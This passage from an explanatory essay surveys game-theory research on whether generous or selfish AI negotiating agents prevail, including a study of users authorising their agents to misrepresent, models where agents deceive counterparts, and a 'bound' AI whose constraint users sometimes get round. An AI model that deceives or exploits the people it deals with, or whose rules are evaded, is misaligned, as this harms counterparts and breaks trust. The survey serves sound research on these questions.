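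*Welcome to the Real World*, by Mell, Lucas and Gratch, reports a less reassuring result. Participants imagined that they had bought software to negotiate for them and rated how likely they would be to authorise various tactics, from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). They then negotiated for ten minutes with an automated agent that was either tough or fair, and rated the tactics again. The analysis covered the 225 people who passed the researchers' checks.

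After facing a tough agent, participants became more willing to let their own agent misrepresent things, and their average rating rose from 3.63 to 4.09. After a fair agent, it went from 3.96 to 3.84. The tough agents made greedy opening demands but never lied, so participants weren't copying a tactic they had seen. Their losses don't fully explain the change either, because the difference remained when the researchers controlled for points earned. Whether the agent was polite or rude made no significant difference.

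This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The people who later met a tough agent happened to start out less willing to authorise lying, so some of their increase may be a return to the average. Afterwards the two groups were only 0.25 points apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Support for tough bargaining, the response one would most expect to change, did not depend on which agent participants had faced. Participants were also rating tactics for an imaginary agent rather than deploying one whose lies might lose them a customer.

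In all these experiments, the person who instructed the agent was also the person it acted for. A Waymo passenger, by contrast, doesn't decide how the car behaves at a four-way stop. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice governments, manufacturers and owners may share such decisions and have competing interests. None of the experiments included a product team responsible for journey times or profit, which could well program less cooperation than a volunteer thinking about air conditioning.

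## When does selection by payoff favour selfish dispositions?

A deployer who makes an agent less generous after a bad deal changes only that agent. Generosity would become rare across AI agents only if less generous agents earned more and people kept or copied them for that reason. Economists have studied this kind of selection for over thirty years, mostly to explain why humans aren't all selfish. In their models, selfish dispositions usually win when nobody can tell them apart from generous ones, but can lose when others can.

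### Indirect evolution

Güth and Yaari introduced the main framework in 1992, and Güth later named it the indirect evolutionary approach. Players choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, which may be for things besides money, such as fairness. Their choices determine their material payoffs, meaning what they earn in money or goods. Preferences that earn their owners higher material payoffs become more common, and any enjoyment a player gets from being fair does not count towards the payoff.

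In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) showed that players with an urge to retaliate can be more successful than players without it, even though retaliating can't undo the harm.

Each part of the framework has a rough equivalent for AI agents:

| In the theory | For AI agents |
|---|---|
| Preferences | A disposition set by training, instructions or fixed rules |
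| Choices | Whether to concede, trust or defect |
| Material payoff | What the deployer gains or loses |
| Spread of successful preferences | Deployers keep or copy an agent, or training reinforces what scored well |

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes preferences as staying fixed while people play and changing only in the long run. Similarly, an AI agent's disposition might stay the same through thousands of conversations and change with the next version.

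The theory can apply to AI agents even though they don't breed. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) notes that the same equations hold if people imitate successful decision rules, or if successful types take part in a larger share of dealings. A negotiating agent that wins more contracts would fit the second case. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, 2022) draws a similar parallel with reinforcement learning, in which rewards update an agent's behaviour much as fitness updates a population.

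A bigger difference is that firms have foresight. A firm can ask how customers would react to a tougher agent before building one, and can reject a profitable design because it is illegal or embarrassing. The theory also usually assumes a huge population, whereas a few companies supply the models behind many AI agents. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, note that small populations can favour spite, which in this literature means a willingness to accept a lower payoff to harm others.

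A 2024 model by Ely and Szentes comes closer to literal breeding. As Ao and Wu (2026) describe it in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, AI is built into machines that copy themselves. AI that promotes its own copying can then spread at the expense of efficient production, especially if others can't fully see how it works.

All of these are results about models, and none of them measured real AI agents.

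### A worked example

Suppose a share x of agents are cooperators and the rest are selfish. Each agent meets one random partner and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator). Selfish agents always defect. Cooperators never mistake each other for selfish agents, so they always cooperate with each other. When a cooperator meets a selfish agent, it detects this with probability q and defects. Otherwise it cooperates.

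| | Partner is a cooperator | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator earns** | 3 | q |
| **Selfish agent earns** | 5 − 4q | 1 |

On average, cooperators earn 3x + q(1 − x) and selfish agents earn x(5 − 4q) + (1 − x). Cooperators therefore do at least as well when

q ≥ (1 + x) / (1 + 3x).

If half the agents are cooperators, cooperators must detect at least 60% of selfish partners to earn at least as much as selfish agents do. With no detection (q = 0), cooperators earn 1.5 and selfish agents earn 3. Perfect detection (q = 1) raises cooperators' payoff to 2 and lowers selfish agents' payoff to 1.

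The required rate depends on how common cooperators already are. It is about 85% if they make up a tenth of the population and 51% if they make up nine tenths. If the actual rate, q, is 60%, cooperators take over from any starting share above half and die out from any share below it. Two markets with the same technology could therefore end up with opposite kinds of agent because they started with different shares of cooperators.

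An unconditional cooperator gains nothing from detection because it cooperates whatever it detects. It earns 3x at any value of q, while a cooperator that acts on what it detects earns q(1 − x) more. If all cooperators were unconditional, selfish agents would always earn more.

The result here depends little on the assumption that cooperators never suspect each other, which may be unrealistic. If each cooperator wrongly suspected another one time in ten, the required detection rate at x = 0.5 would rise from 60% to about 62%.

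### When the counterparts are people

The example draws both sides from a single population, so cooperative agents benefit from meeting each other. According to *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), nearly all work on stability in this field also assumes a single population. But many AI agents deal mainly with people, whose dispositions don't spread or disappear depending on what they earn from machines.

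Suppose instead that agents meet only people, and that a fixed share x of them cooperate unless they detect a selfish agent. A generous agent that detects exploiters with probability a earns 3x + a(1 − x). If cooperative people detect a selfish agent with probability h, it earns x(5 − 4h) + (1 − x).

Even if the generous agent detects every exploiter, it earns at least as much as the selfish one only if people detect selfish agents at least half the time. If people never detect them, and at least some people cooperate, the selfish agent always earns more. Detecting exploiters stops the generous agent from losing money to them, but it still gives up what it could have gained by exploiting cooperative people. The LLM customers in the contract games described earlier made some of their money this way.

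This result is for a single meeting. People who deal with the same agent repeatedly can learn what it is like.

### When nobody can tell

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied players who can't observe each other's preferences. According to Heifetz and colleagues' summary, an outcome can then be stable only if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could earn more by changing only their own action. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

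Selfishness doesn't win every game, however. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is also a Nash equilibrium, because a player who defects on a cooperator earns less. A generous disposition can survive there even when other players can't see it. As Ao and Wu describe the general conclusion, material self-interest is "weakly favored" when partners meet at random and preferences are hidden.

If players can see each other's preferences reliably enough, however, Dekel and colleagues found that only efficient outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, are stable. The reason is the "secret handshake" argument, which Robson introduced in 1990. A few newcomers to a population of defectors might cooperate with other newcomers they recognise and defect on everyone else. They earn 1 from the defectors, like everybody else, but 3 when they recognise each other, so they spread.

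Even rare recognition can have this effect. If each newcomer recognises the other only one time in ten, a pair of newcomers averages 1.29 each, while defectors earn 1. The cooperators in the worked example trusted strangers, so they needed near-perfect detection when they were rare. These newcomers can manage with less because they don't trust strangers. Guarded cooperation can therefore get started where a more trusting kind would fail, although a shop can hardly have its agent treat every new customer as a defector.

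How much a signal reveals about a player's preferences matters more than how often players receive it. Dekel and colleagues showed that a fully revealing signal can upset an established equilibrium even if players seldom receive it. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that an almost uninformative signal can't upset a strict Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, however often players receive it.

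The information AI agents currently reveal about themselves is closer to Pardo's case. Ao and Wu cite the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between agents, which requires an agent to publish an "Agent Card" with its provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't certify how the agent will behave. Counterparts can sometimes guess the underlying model from its writing style. But two shops can run the same model with very different instructions about discounts, so a customer who identifies the model still doesn't know its instructions.

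### Why a distorted preference can earn more

In *What to maximize if you must* (2007), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel showed that players can earn more by caring about something other than their own payoff. In almost every game of the kind they studied, almost any type of departure from caring only about one's own payoff raises that payoff when present in some amount.

They explain this by separating two effects of a disposition. The direct effect is that the player's choices aren't quite the most profitable, which lowers the player's payoff very little if the distortion is small. The indirect effect is that others see the disposition and change their own behaviour, which can raise the player's payoff by much more.

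DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with a game from earlier work by Bester and Güth. Each player chooses a level of activity a and earns a(10 + κb − a), where b is the other player's activity and the 10 is chosen here for convenience. Each player's activity helps the other if κ is positive, as when two firms promote the same town to tourists, and harms the other if κ is negative, as when two firms flood the same market. A player may also put a weight α on the other's payoff, where a positive α means altruism and a negative α means spite. Possajennikov showed in 2000 that selection settles on α = κ/(2 − κ), provided that players can see each other's α and respond to it rationally.

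| Material payoffs | Activity helps the other (κ = 0.5, stable α = 0.33) | Activity harms the other (κ = −0.5, stable α = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish players | 44.44 each | 16.00 each |
| Player with the stable α, facing a selfish player | 44.63 | 16.07 |
| Selfish player, facing a player with the stable α | 46.49 | 15.58 |
| Two players with the stable α | 46.88 each | 15.63 each |

In the helpful game, the selfish player earns more than the altruist it faces. Altruism spreads anyway, because the altruist earns more than a selfish player would in the same position. An agent can therefore earn less than its selfish counterpart in every deal and still have the disposition that earns the most. In the harmful game, the same process selects for spite and lowers everyone's payoff.

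Generosity loses its advantage if the counterpart doesn't respond to the agent's disposition. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish counterpart defects whatever it knows about the agent, so generosity only lowers the agent's payoff. An agent can also gain from being visibly tough. Heifetz and colleagues cite related work by Heifetz and Segev in which tough dispositions emerge in bargaining. A buyer who visibly won't pay more than a certain price may get a concession that a reasonable buyer would not.

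DiGiovanni and colleagues also object that players in these models always respond rationally to each other's preferences, which lets a spiteful player pressure a selfish one. A player that commits to a fixed action can ignore that pressure. Once such players are allowed, altruism and spite are no longer the only stable possibilities. If thinking through a response lowers a player's payoff even slightly, selection in a single game favours players that always take the selfish equilibrium action.

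One study found that altruism and spite can return when players face several different games. Learning a separate action for each game then takes more effort than applying one preference to all of them. In the study's simulations, altruism emerged when helpful and harmful games were equally common and their effects equally strong. But when the harmful effects were strong and the helpful ones weak, a small proportion of harmful games was enough to produce spite.

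DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that reinforcement-learning agents trained together might develop preferences of this kind if their tasks fit the assumptions. By this reasoning, a general-purpose model that handles many kinds of deal would be more likely to develop them than a bot that only sets prices.

### Delegation as commitment

A firm can choose a disposition because it changes how others behave, without waiting for selection to find it. Ao and Wu trace this idea to Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, who showed in 1991 that people who delegate to agents under publicly visible contracts can sustain cooperation they couldn't reach by playing the game themselves.

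Suppose two owners of computer programs each publish the instruction "cooperate if the other agent has this same instruction, and otherwise defect". Both earn 3. An owner who switches to "always defect" gets only 1, because the other agent reads the new instruction and defects too. Tennenholtz (2004) developed this approach for programs that can inspect each other. It is fragile if the instructions must match word for word, and Cooper and colleagues (2025) studied versions in which programs simulate each other instead.

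The arrangement works only if counterparts can see the real instructions and the owner can't secretly replace them. According to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), even slight noise in what the second player sees can remove the advantage of committing first. A second player who is already sure what the first has chosen will dismiss any sign to the contrary as an error, so the first has no reason to honour the commitment.

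That seems to contradict the finding in *What to maximize if you must* that selfishness need not prevail even when players observe preferences imperfectly. The results probably differ because evolutionary models start with a mixture of types, so even an imperfect signal carries information. A customer who has met both generous and stingy shopping agents has reason to look for signs of either, unlike one who assumes that every firm tells its agent to be stingy.

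### Matching like with like

Generous agents can also survive when nobody can observe their preferences, if they mostly meet each other. Heller and Mohlin cite Alger and Weibull (2013) for this result about assortative matching, which applies to non-selfish preferences more generally.

In the worked example, suppose that all cooperators are unconditional and that a share r of meetings are always between agents of the same type, while the rest are random. Cooperators then do at least as well as selfish agents if r is at least (1 + x)/(3 + x), where x is the cooperators' share of the population. This threshold rises from a third when cooperators are very rare to a half when nearly everyone cooperates. Unlike detection, matching therefore helps most when cooperators are rare. If r is 0.4, they spread from small numbers but stop at a third of the population.

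A marketplace that admitted only agents with audited limits on their conduct could create this kind of matching. A robotaxi has no such protection, because it meets whichever driver is at the junction. Matching can also work against generous agents, because exploiters have reason to seek them out. Customers can tell each other which agents give in, as Anthropic's employees did when they shared discount codes.

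Letting players choose their partners doesn't guarantee a generous outcome. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), selfish preferences protect players from exploitation, but selfish players can get stuck in inefficient play with each other. Players who prefer the highest joint payoff avoid this inefficiency, but their preferences can also fail to prevail.

### Mimics

Selfish agents can gain by faking any signal that earns trust. Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience can benefit its owner because others partly see it, and he recognised that selfish people might imitate the signs. In the worked example with x = 0.5, a selfish agent that lowers its chance of detection from 80% to 50% earns 0.6 more per meeting. If every selfish agent did this, detection would fall below the 60% that cooperators need. Ao and Wu cite Robson and Samuelson's warning that such mimicry can lead to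 an endless cycle of new signals and new mimics. In Ao and Wu's own model of AI that cannot defect, a selfish user can send the trusted signal only by giving up the chance to cheat.

Heller and Mohlin built a model in which the ability to deceive evolves together with preferences. Each player has a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels subtract more from its payoff. A more sophisticated player has some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated one. If it succeeds, the deceiver sees the other player's preferences and can make that player believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences.

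In almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable in this model. In games that meet a further mild condition, as the Prisoner's Dilemma does, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the "effective cost of deception". This is the smallest ratio, across the higher levels, of a level's extra cost to its chance of fooling a player at the lowest level.

With the payoffs used here, cheating a cooperator gains 2. If the only available upgrade reduces the payoff by 0.5 and works one time in five, the effective loss is 2.5 and cooperation survives. If it works half the time, the effective loss is 1 and cooperation is no longer stable. General defection isn't stable in the model either, because it is inefficient, so the population has no stable state. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue instead that defection could be stable, because the secret handshake that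 rules out inefficient outcomes is itself a complicated strategy and carries a penalty for its complexity.

Deception may cost the deployers of AI agents little, because a more capable model bought for other reasons may also be better at deceiving. In Heller and Mohlin's model, though, deception works only against a less sophisticated opponent, so the generous agents most at risk would be cheap ones that deal with much more capable counterparts.

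## Can an AI that always cooperates keep its users?

An AI that cannot cheat gives other people a reason to trust its user, but it leaves that user defenceless against people who use a different AI. In Ao and Wu's model of demand over time, the AI makes cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail, and this success gradually reduces the number of people who want the AI.

### Two kinds of AI and two kinds of people

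Each person picks an AI to act for them, and random pairs then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. One option, the bound AI, can only cooperate. Ao and Wu call it "moral AI", but the name refers only to this restriction, and the AI needn't have any values. The other option, the free AI, lets its user choose whether to cooperate or defect. Neither AI costs anything, and each player sees which one the other has picked before the game begins.

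Ao and Wu note that OpenAI and Anthropic already build some rules into their models that users cannot override. But none of the rules they describe forbids taking advantage of a trading partner, so an AI bound not to do so is still hypothetical.

The people are either selfish or conditional cooperators, and nobody can see which type another person is. Selfish people care only about their material payoff. Conditional cooperators get an extra benefit, b, when both sides cooperate. This benefit is satisfaction, not money, so it affects what they choose but doesn't help their type spread.

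Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) and b = 3. A conditional cooperator then values mutual cooperation at 6, which is more than the 5 it would get from cheating.

Suppose first that there is no AI. If a conditional cooperator thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 6p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good if p is at least 1/2. Selfish people always defect, so conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. The general formula for this threshold is

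(P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S).

Below it, everybody defects and earns 1.

### Who picks the bound AI?

Conditional cooperators who meet a bound AI know it will cooperate, so they cooperate too. This allows some cooperation even when conditional cooperators make up well under half the population. Conditional cooperators who keep the free AI still defect on each other, because they can't tell each other from selfish people.

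For a conditional cooperator, the effect of switching from the free AI to the bound one depends on the partner:

- With a conditional cooperator who has the free AI, mutual defection becomes mutual cooperation, a gain of 5.
- With a selfish person, the payoff falls from 1 to 0, a loss of 1.
- With anyone who has the bound AI, nothing changes, because both sides cooperate either way.

If a share x of people are conditional cooperators and nobody has the bound AI yet, the first person to switch gains 5x and loses 1 − x on average. Switching is worthwhile if x is above 1/6, or in general above

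(P − S) / (R + b − S).

Selfish people never pick the bound AI, since they would have to give up cheating.

Now suppose that 30% of people are conditional cooperators. As more of them adopt the bound AI, fewer who still use the free AI remain to be won over, so the gain from adopting shrinks. The gain equals the expected loss when 5 × 0.3 × (1 − m) = 0.7, where m is the share of conditional cooperators who have adopted the bound AI. This gives m = 53%, or 16% of the whole population.

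| With 30% conditional cooperators | Material payoff | Payoff including satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with the bound AI | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Conditional cooperator with the free AI | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| Average conditional cooperator | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| Selfish person | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Anyone, if there were no AI | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Everyone is better off by their own standards than they would be without AI, and conditional cooperators are more satisfied than selfish people. But people who use the bound AI earn less money than they would if nobody had an AI. Selfish people earn the most because they collect 5 whenever they meet a bound AI.

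### How demand disappears

Selfish people get a higher material payoff than conditional cooperators (1.64 against 1.10), so the share of conditional cooperators falls. The bound AI then becomes less attractive to the remaining conditional cooperators, because they meet fewer people it would win over and more who would exploit it.

| Share of conditional cooperators | Of these, share using the bound AI | Their average material payoff | Selfish people's material payoff |
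|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adoption of the bound AI approaches zero as the share of conditional cooperators approaches a sixth. Conditional cooperators don't die out, because once nobody uses the bound AI, everyone defects and earns the same, so selection stops.

Without the bound AI, conditional cooperators would have remained 30% of the population, although they would never have cooperated. If they began as more than half of the population, their share could fall even without AI, but no lower than half. With the bound AI, it can fall to a sixth.

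Conditional cooperators decline further if they care more about cooperation. With b = 9 instead of 3, they keep using the bound AI until they make up only a twelfth of the population. The extra satisfaction makes them willing to bear larger material losses, but it does not offset those losses in selection.

In this model, human preferences evolve while the AI's design stays fixed, so the agent loses its users without becoming less generous. Ao and Wu contrast this with Hendrycks's argument that competition favours AI systems without moral constraints, since in their model the constraint attracts users.

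### If the constraint is hard to see or sometimes fails

Ao and Wu then relax the assumption that everyone can see which AI a partner uses. Suppose each player sees it only with probability ρ. An unseen constraint can't persuade anyone to cooperate, but it still prevents the user from defecting. The share at which adoption stops rises to

(P − S) / (ρ(R + b − S)).

With the payoffs above, conditional cooperators give up on the bound AI when their share of the population falls to a sixth if players always see the other's AI. That threshold rises to about 21% if they see it 80% of the time (ρ = 0.8), and to a third if they see it half the time. More conditional cooperators therefore survive, but only because they give up on the bound AI sooner. If they made up 30% of the population and ρ were one half, nobody would adopt the bound AI and everyone would defect. In this example, the formula holds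 only if ρ is above a third. Ao and Wu don't work out the full result for lower visibility, but they show that selfish people still earn at least as much.

An unreliable constraint has the opposite effect. Suppose the bound AI fails to bind with probability ε, for example because its user has found a way around it, and the other player can't tell when this happens. If failures are rare, conditional cooperators still respond to the bound AI by cooperating. Its user gets almost the full benefit of the commitment and can sometimes defect in self-defence. This makes the AI more attractive, and adoption stops only at

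(1 − ε)(P − S) / ((1 − ε)(R + b − S) + ε(T − P)).

A failure rate of 10% lowers the stopping point only slightly, from 16.7% to 15.5%. In this example, the result holds for failure rates below a third. Making the bound AI fail more often keeps it in use for longer but also lets selection against conditional cooperators go further.

### The right to refuse

The most important extension lets players refuse to deal with each other. Each player sees the other's AI and then decides whether to go ahead. If either declines, both get a payoff o, which is between the 0 a player gets for cooperating alone and the 3 each gets when both cooperate.

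One equilibrium then solves the problem completely, because everyone uses the bound AI and declines to deal with anyone who doesn't. All players earn 3, and a selfish person who switched to the free AI would find no partners and earn only o. Selfish people therefore cooperate too, and selection does not favour them.

But the same rules also allow worse equilibria. If declining is worth 0.5 and more than a sixth of people are conditional cooperators, the original pattern of exploitation can continue, because users of the bound AI may prefer going ahead to declining. When they meet a free AI, there is a one in six chance that its user is a conditional cooperator, so going ahead is worth 1 to them on average, counting satisfaction, which is more than the 0.5 from declining.

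Refusal can even hurt conditional cooperators in a population where nobody would have adopted the bound AI without the option to refuse. Suppose conditional cooperators make up 10% of people, all of them use the bound AI, and they refuse to deal with the selfish 90%. Nobody exploits them, but they earn only 0.5 each time they refuse, while selfish people earn 1 from each other. Their material payoff averages 0.75, compared with 0.95 for selfish people.

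The model doesn't predict which equilibrium a real market would reach. The good one also depends on people being able to recognise a free AI. Ao and Wu don't model refusal and imperfect visibility together, but a simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose everyone else uses the bound AI and declining gives a payoff of 2. A selfish person who switches to the free AI gets 2 when the partner notices and 5 when the partner doesn't, so switching raises their average payoff if partners notice less than two thirds of the time.

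Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found that letting players leave doesn't guarantee cooperation. Players in their model could promise to cooperate, and then cooperate, defect or leave. The option to leave made them slightly more willing to promise. But once promising reduced a player's payoff even slightly, cooperation fell to almost nothing, and players tended to leave instead.

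A large enough reward for players who promised and then cooperated restored cooperation. Rewarding everyone who promised and didn't defect worked less well, because players could promise, leave and still collect the reward. Unlike the bound AI, these players could break their promises, so the results don't carry over directly, but they suggest that Ao and Wu's assumption of costless commitment matters.

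### How realistic are the assumptions?

Ao and Wu prove their results mathematically and don't test them on real users. Adding a cost to their model, so that the bound AI costs its user 0.5 more than the free one, raises the adoption cutoff from a sixth to a quarter. Much like poor visibility, the cost makes conditional cooperators abandon the AI sooner, and more of them survive. The cost could be a subscription, or the business lost because the AI can't use a tactic that its rivals can.

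A more serious limitation is that the model matches users with partners at random for a single interaction, so a user who refuses a partner can't look for another, and nobody gains a reputation. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* lets players leave a partner for someone better. It finds that two kinds of preference do well if players can see each other's types. Some players put the highest joint payoff first and their own payoff second. Others care only about dealings with their own kind and seek the highest joint payoff within that group.

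If types are hidden, only the second kind keeps its advantage in general. Players who only want the highest joint payoff, whoever receives it, can still be exploited because they may accept a bad share. By this reasoning, a bound AI would be safer for people who deal only with others who use the same AI than for people who deal with anyone.

The assumption that preferences follow material payoffs seems hardest to defend for individuals. Conditional cooperators in the example are more satisfied than selfish people, so it isn't obvious why they or their children would become selfish. The assumption fits firms better, because a firm that keeps losing money may close or be sold even if its principled owner is satisfied.

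Timing is another problem because, in the model, preferences change slowly and the AI doesn't change at all, whereas companies revise AI products within months. A company whose customers earned 0.90 while others earned 1.64 would probably alter the product long before its customers' morals changed. It might add a right to refuse or loosen the constraint.

### AI that discriminates between partners

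Ao and Wu also leave out an obvious product, an AI bound to cooperate with cooperators and defect on everyone else. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of AI with one that always cooperates. In that model, though, the AI agents are people's partners and don't act on anyone's behalf. Only the people change their behavior, by copying other players.

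Samaritan AI, which cooperates with everyone, produced more human cooperation when payoffs had little effect on whom people copied. Discriminatory AI, which cooperates only with cooperators, did better when people almost always copied whoever earned more.

With the payoffs used earlier, a person who meets a Samaritan gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so Samaritans reward exploitation. They help only as role models, because people sometimes copy them and they never copy a defector. A person who meets a Discriminatory AI gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is the better choice. But this AI defects against defectors, so it gives them no example of cooperation to copy.

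*Discriminatory or Samaritan -- which AI is needed for humanity?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, includes equations that can be used to calculate how many AI agents each approach needs. The table shows the share of all players that must be AI for every human to end up cooperating, if a few humans cooperate at the start. It assumes a very large population in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2.

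| Chance of copying someone who earns 1 less | Samaritan AI needed | Discriminatory AI needed |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 10% | 50% |
| 27% | 63% | 50% |
| 0.7% | 99% | 50% |

Samaritans are therefore very effective among people who copy others almost at random, but nearly useless among people who copy whoever earns more. A market in which deployers compare their agents' profits is closer to the bottom row.

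Zimmaro and colleagues also found that cooperation increases if people can identify AI agents and ignore how well they perform. Samaritans do badly because defectors exploit them, so people are more likely to copy them when earnings don't matter. If people in the bottom row copied AI agents half the time regardless of payoff, the share of Samaritans needed would fall from 99% to about 66%.

Both types of AI face less pressure in this model than they would in a market. The number of AI agents is fixed, so nobody withdraws a Samaritan AI, however much it loses. The 2023 version also assumes that the AI knows perfectly what each person intends to do, which greatly helps the Discriminatory type. The study shows how generous AI might affect people but doesn't address who would pay for it.

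### Refusing unfair offers

A follow-up paper, *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI agents that refuse unfair offers can promote fairness more than those that make fair offers. It used the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. Proposers offered either half of the sum or a tenth. The model had 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, with AI agents added to either group.

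When payoffs had little influence on whom people copied, a single AI receiver that refused low offers was enough to make nearly all proposers offer half and nearly all receivers insist on it. When people chose whom to copy almost entirely by payoff, it took about 58 such receivers. AI proposers that always offered half had no effect in that case, however many there were.

In this model, a guarded agent makes people more generous than a generous agent does. As a receiver, the guarded agent rejects low offers, which makes them less profitable. A generous proposer doesn't change how profitable low offers are for other proposers. It also gives receivers no reason to insist on a fair share, because those who would have accepted less get half anyway.

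The researchers also tested an AI proposer that predicts what each receiver will accept, and offers half only to those who would refuse less. It outperformed both of the other AI types over a wide range of conditions, particularly when people copied mainly by payoff. But it makes the population fairer by giving a tenth to anyone who would accept that little. Its design gives no weight to those people's interests, so it isn't benevolent in the sense used earlier.

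## When do generous strategies survive repeated dealings?

Most of the models so far pair strangers for a single game, so a cheat never meets the victim again. When the same two players meet again, each can respond to what the other did last time, which theorists call direct reciprocity. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* recounts that the biologist Robert Trivers listed a high chance of meeting again among the conditions for direct reciprocity.

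How high the chance must be depends on the strategy. Consider tit-for-tat, the copying strategy that GPT-5.2 roughly followed in the chat experiment, with the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). Suppose that after each round there is a chance w of another. Someone who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player earns 3 a round, while someone who always defects earns 5 once and 1 from then on. Cooperating earns at least as much if

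w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 0.5.

A relationship that lasts two rounds on average is therefore enough to deter a permanent defector, but not someone who defects, cooperates during the retaliation, and then defects again, alternately earning 5 and 0. Deterring that player takes a w of at least (T − R) / (R − S), or 2/3, which means three rounds on average.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) states that long games have so many equilibria that equilibrium analysis can't predict which one a population will reach.

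### How much forgiveness is safe?

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating when one misreads a late delivery as a broken promise and retaliates. They then take turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts them. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that their long-run payoff falls to that of two players who choose at random, which here is 2.25 a round instead of 3. If mistakes are rarer, the payoff takes longer to fall but still falls to the same level.

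Generous tit-for-tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1992, always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. When two players both use it with q at one third, a single mistake leads to only two rounds of retaliation on average. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, they average 2.97 points a round under the standard payoffs, compared with 3 for unbroken cooperation.

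Too much forgiveness invites exploitation, and two kinds of exploiter set the limit. Someone who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 immediately, but loses 3 in the next round if the agent doesn't forgive. This doesn't pay if q is at most 1 − (T − R) / (R − S), or 1/3. A permanent defector earns 1 + 4q a round, which is no better than cooperating if q is at most (R − P) / (T − P), or 1/2. An agent that wants to deter both must keep to the lower limit:

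min{1 − (T − R) / (R − S), (R − P) / (T − P)} = 1/3.

That figure applies to a relationship with no foreseeable end. In a shorter one, the agent has less time to retaliate, so the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3w).

| Average number of rounds | Largest safe rate of forgiveness |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 30% |
| No end | 33% |

### Strict players have to come first

A population doesn't easily reach generous tit-for-tat. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, as Wolfe and Plotkin summarise them, players who copied successful strategies usually ended up always defecting. Occasionally tit-for-tat spread first, and generous tit-for-tat could then replace it and hold out against defectors. Sigmund told Discover that he didn't want to give the impression that this happy ending was usual. In later models that added mutation, populations cycled indefinitely between cooperation and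 defection.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players who learned instead of imitating others. Each player kept adjusting its strategy in whatever direction most increased its payoff against everyone else, which is closer to how developers train AI agents. A player who cooperated gave up half as much as the partner gained. Cooperating more therefore benefited a player only if it made partners at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate in return.

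At first, few partners reciprocated that strongly, so players became much less forgiving. When all players learned at the same rate, they all ended up always defecting. But when learning rates varied widely, the population reached generous tit-for-tat, because the slow learners were still returning cooperation after the others had stopped forgiving, which gave the faster learners a reason to cooperate again.

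If this carried over to markets, an industry whose firms all retrained their agents at the same pace after losses would be in more danger than one where some firms reacted slowly. But each simulated player's strategy consisted of only two probabilities, and players never misjudged which change would bring the highest payoff.

### Extortionate and generous strategies

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some simple strategies can force an unfair split on the other player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which theorists had generally assumed was impossible. They called the wider family zero-determinant strategies because a determinant becomes zero in one step of the proof.

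A player X who uses one needs to remember only the previous round. X chooses four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have gone. With the right probabilities, the two players' long-run average scores obey a fixed relation, whatever the other player, Y, does:

s_X − L = χ(s_Y − L).

Here s_X and s_Y are the scores, L is a baseline, and χ sets how unequal the split is. If χ is 1, the players earn the same, as they do on average when one of them plays tit-for-tat.

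An extortionate strategy sets the baseline at 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and sets χ above 1. If χ is 3, X's gain over the baseline is three times Y's. Y's best response is to cooperate every time, which earns Y about 1.91 and X about 3.73. Y would prefer the 3 from mutual cooperation, but 1.91 is better than the 1 from refusing to cooperate.

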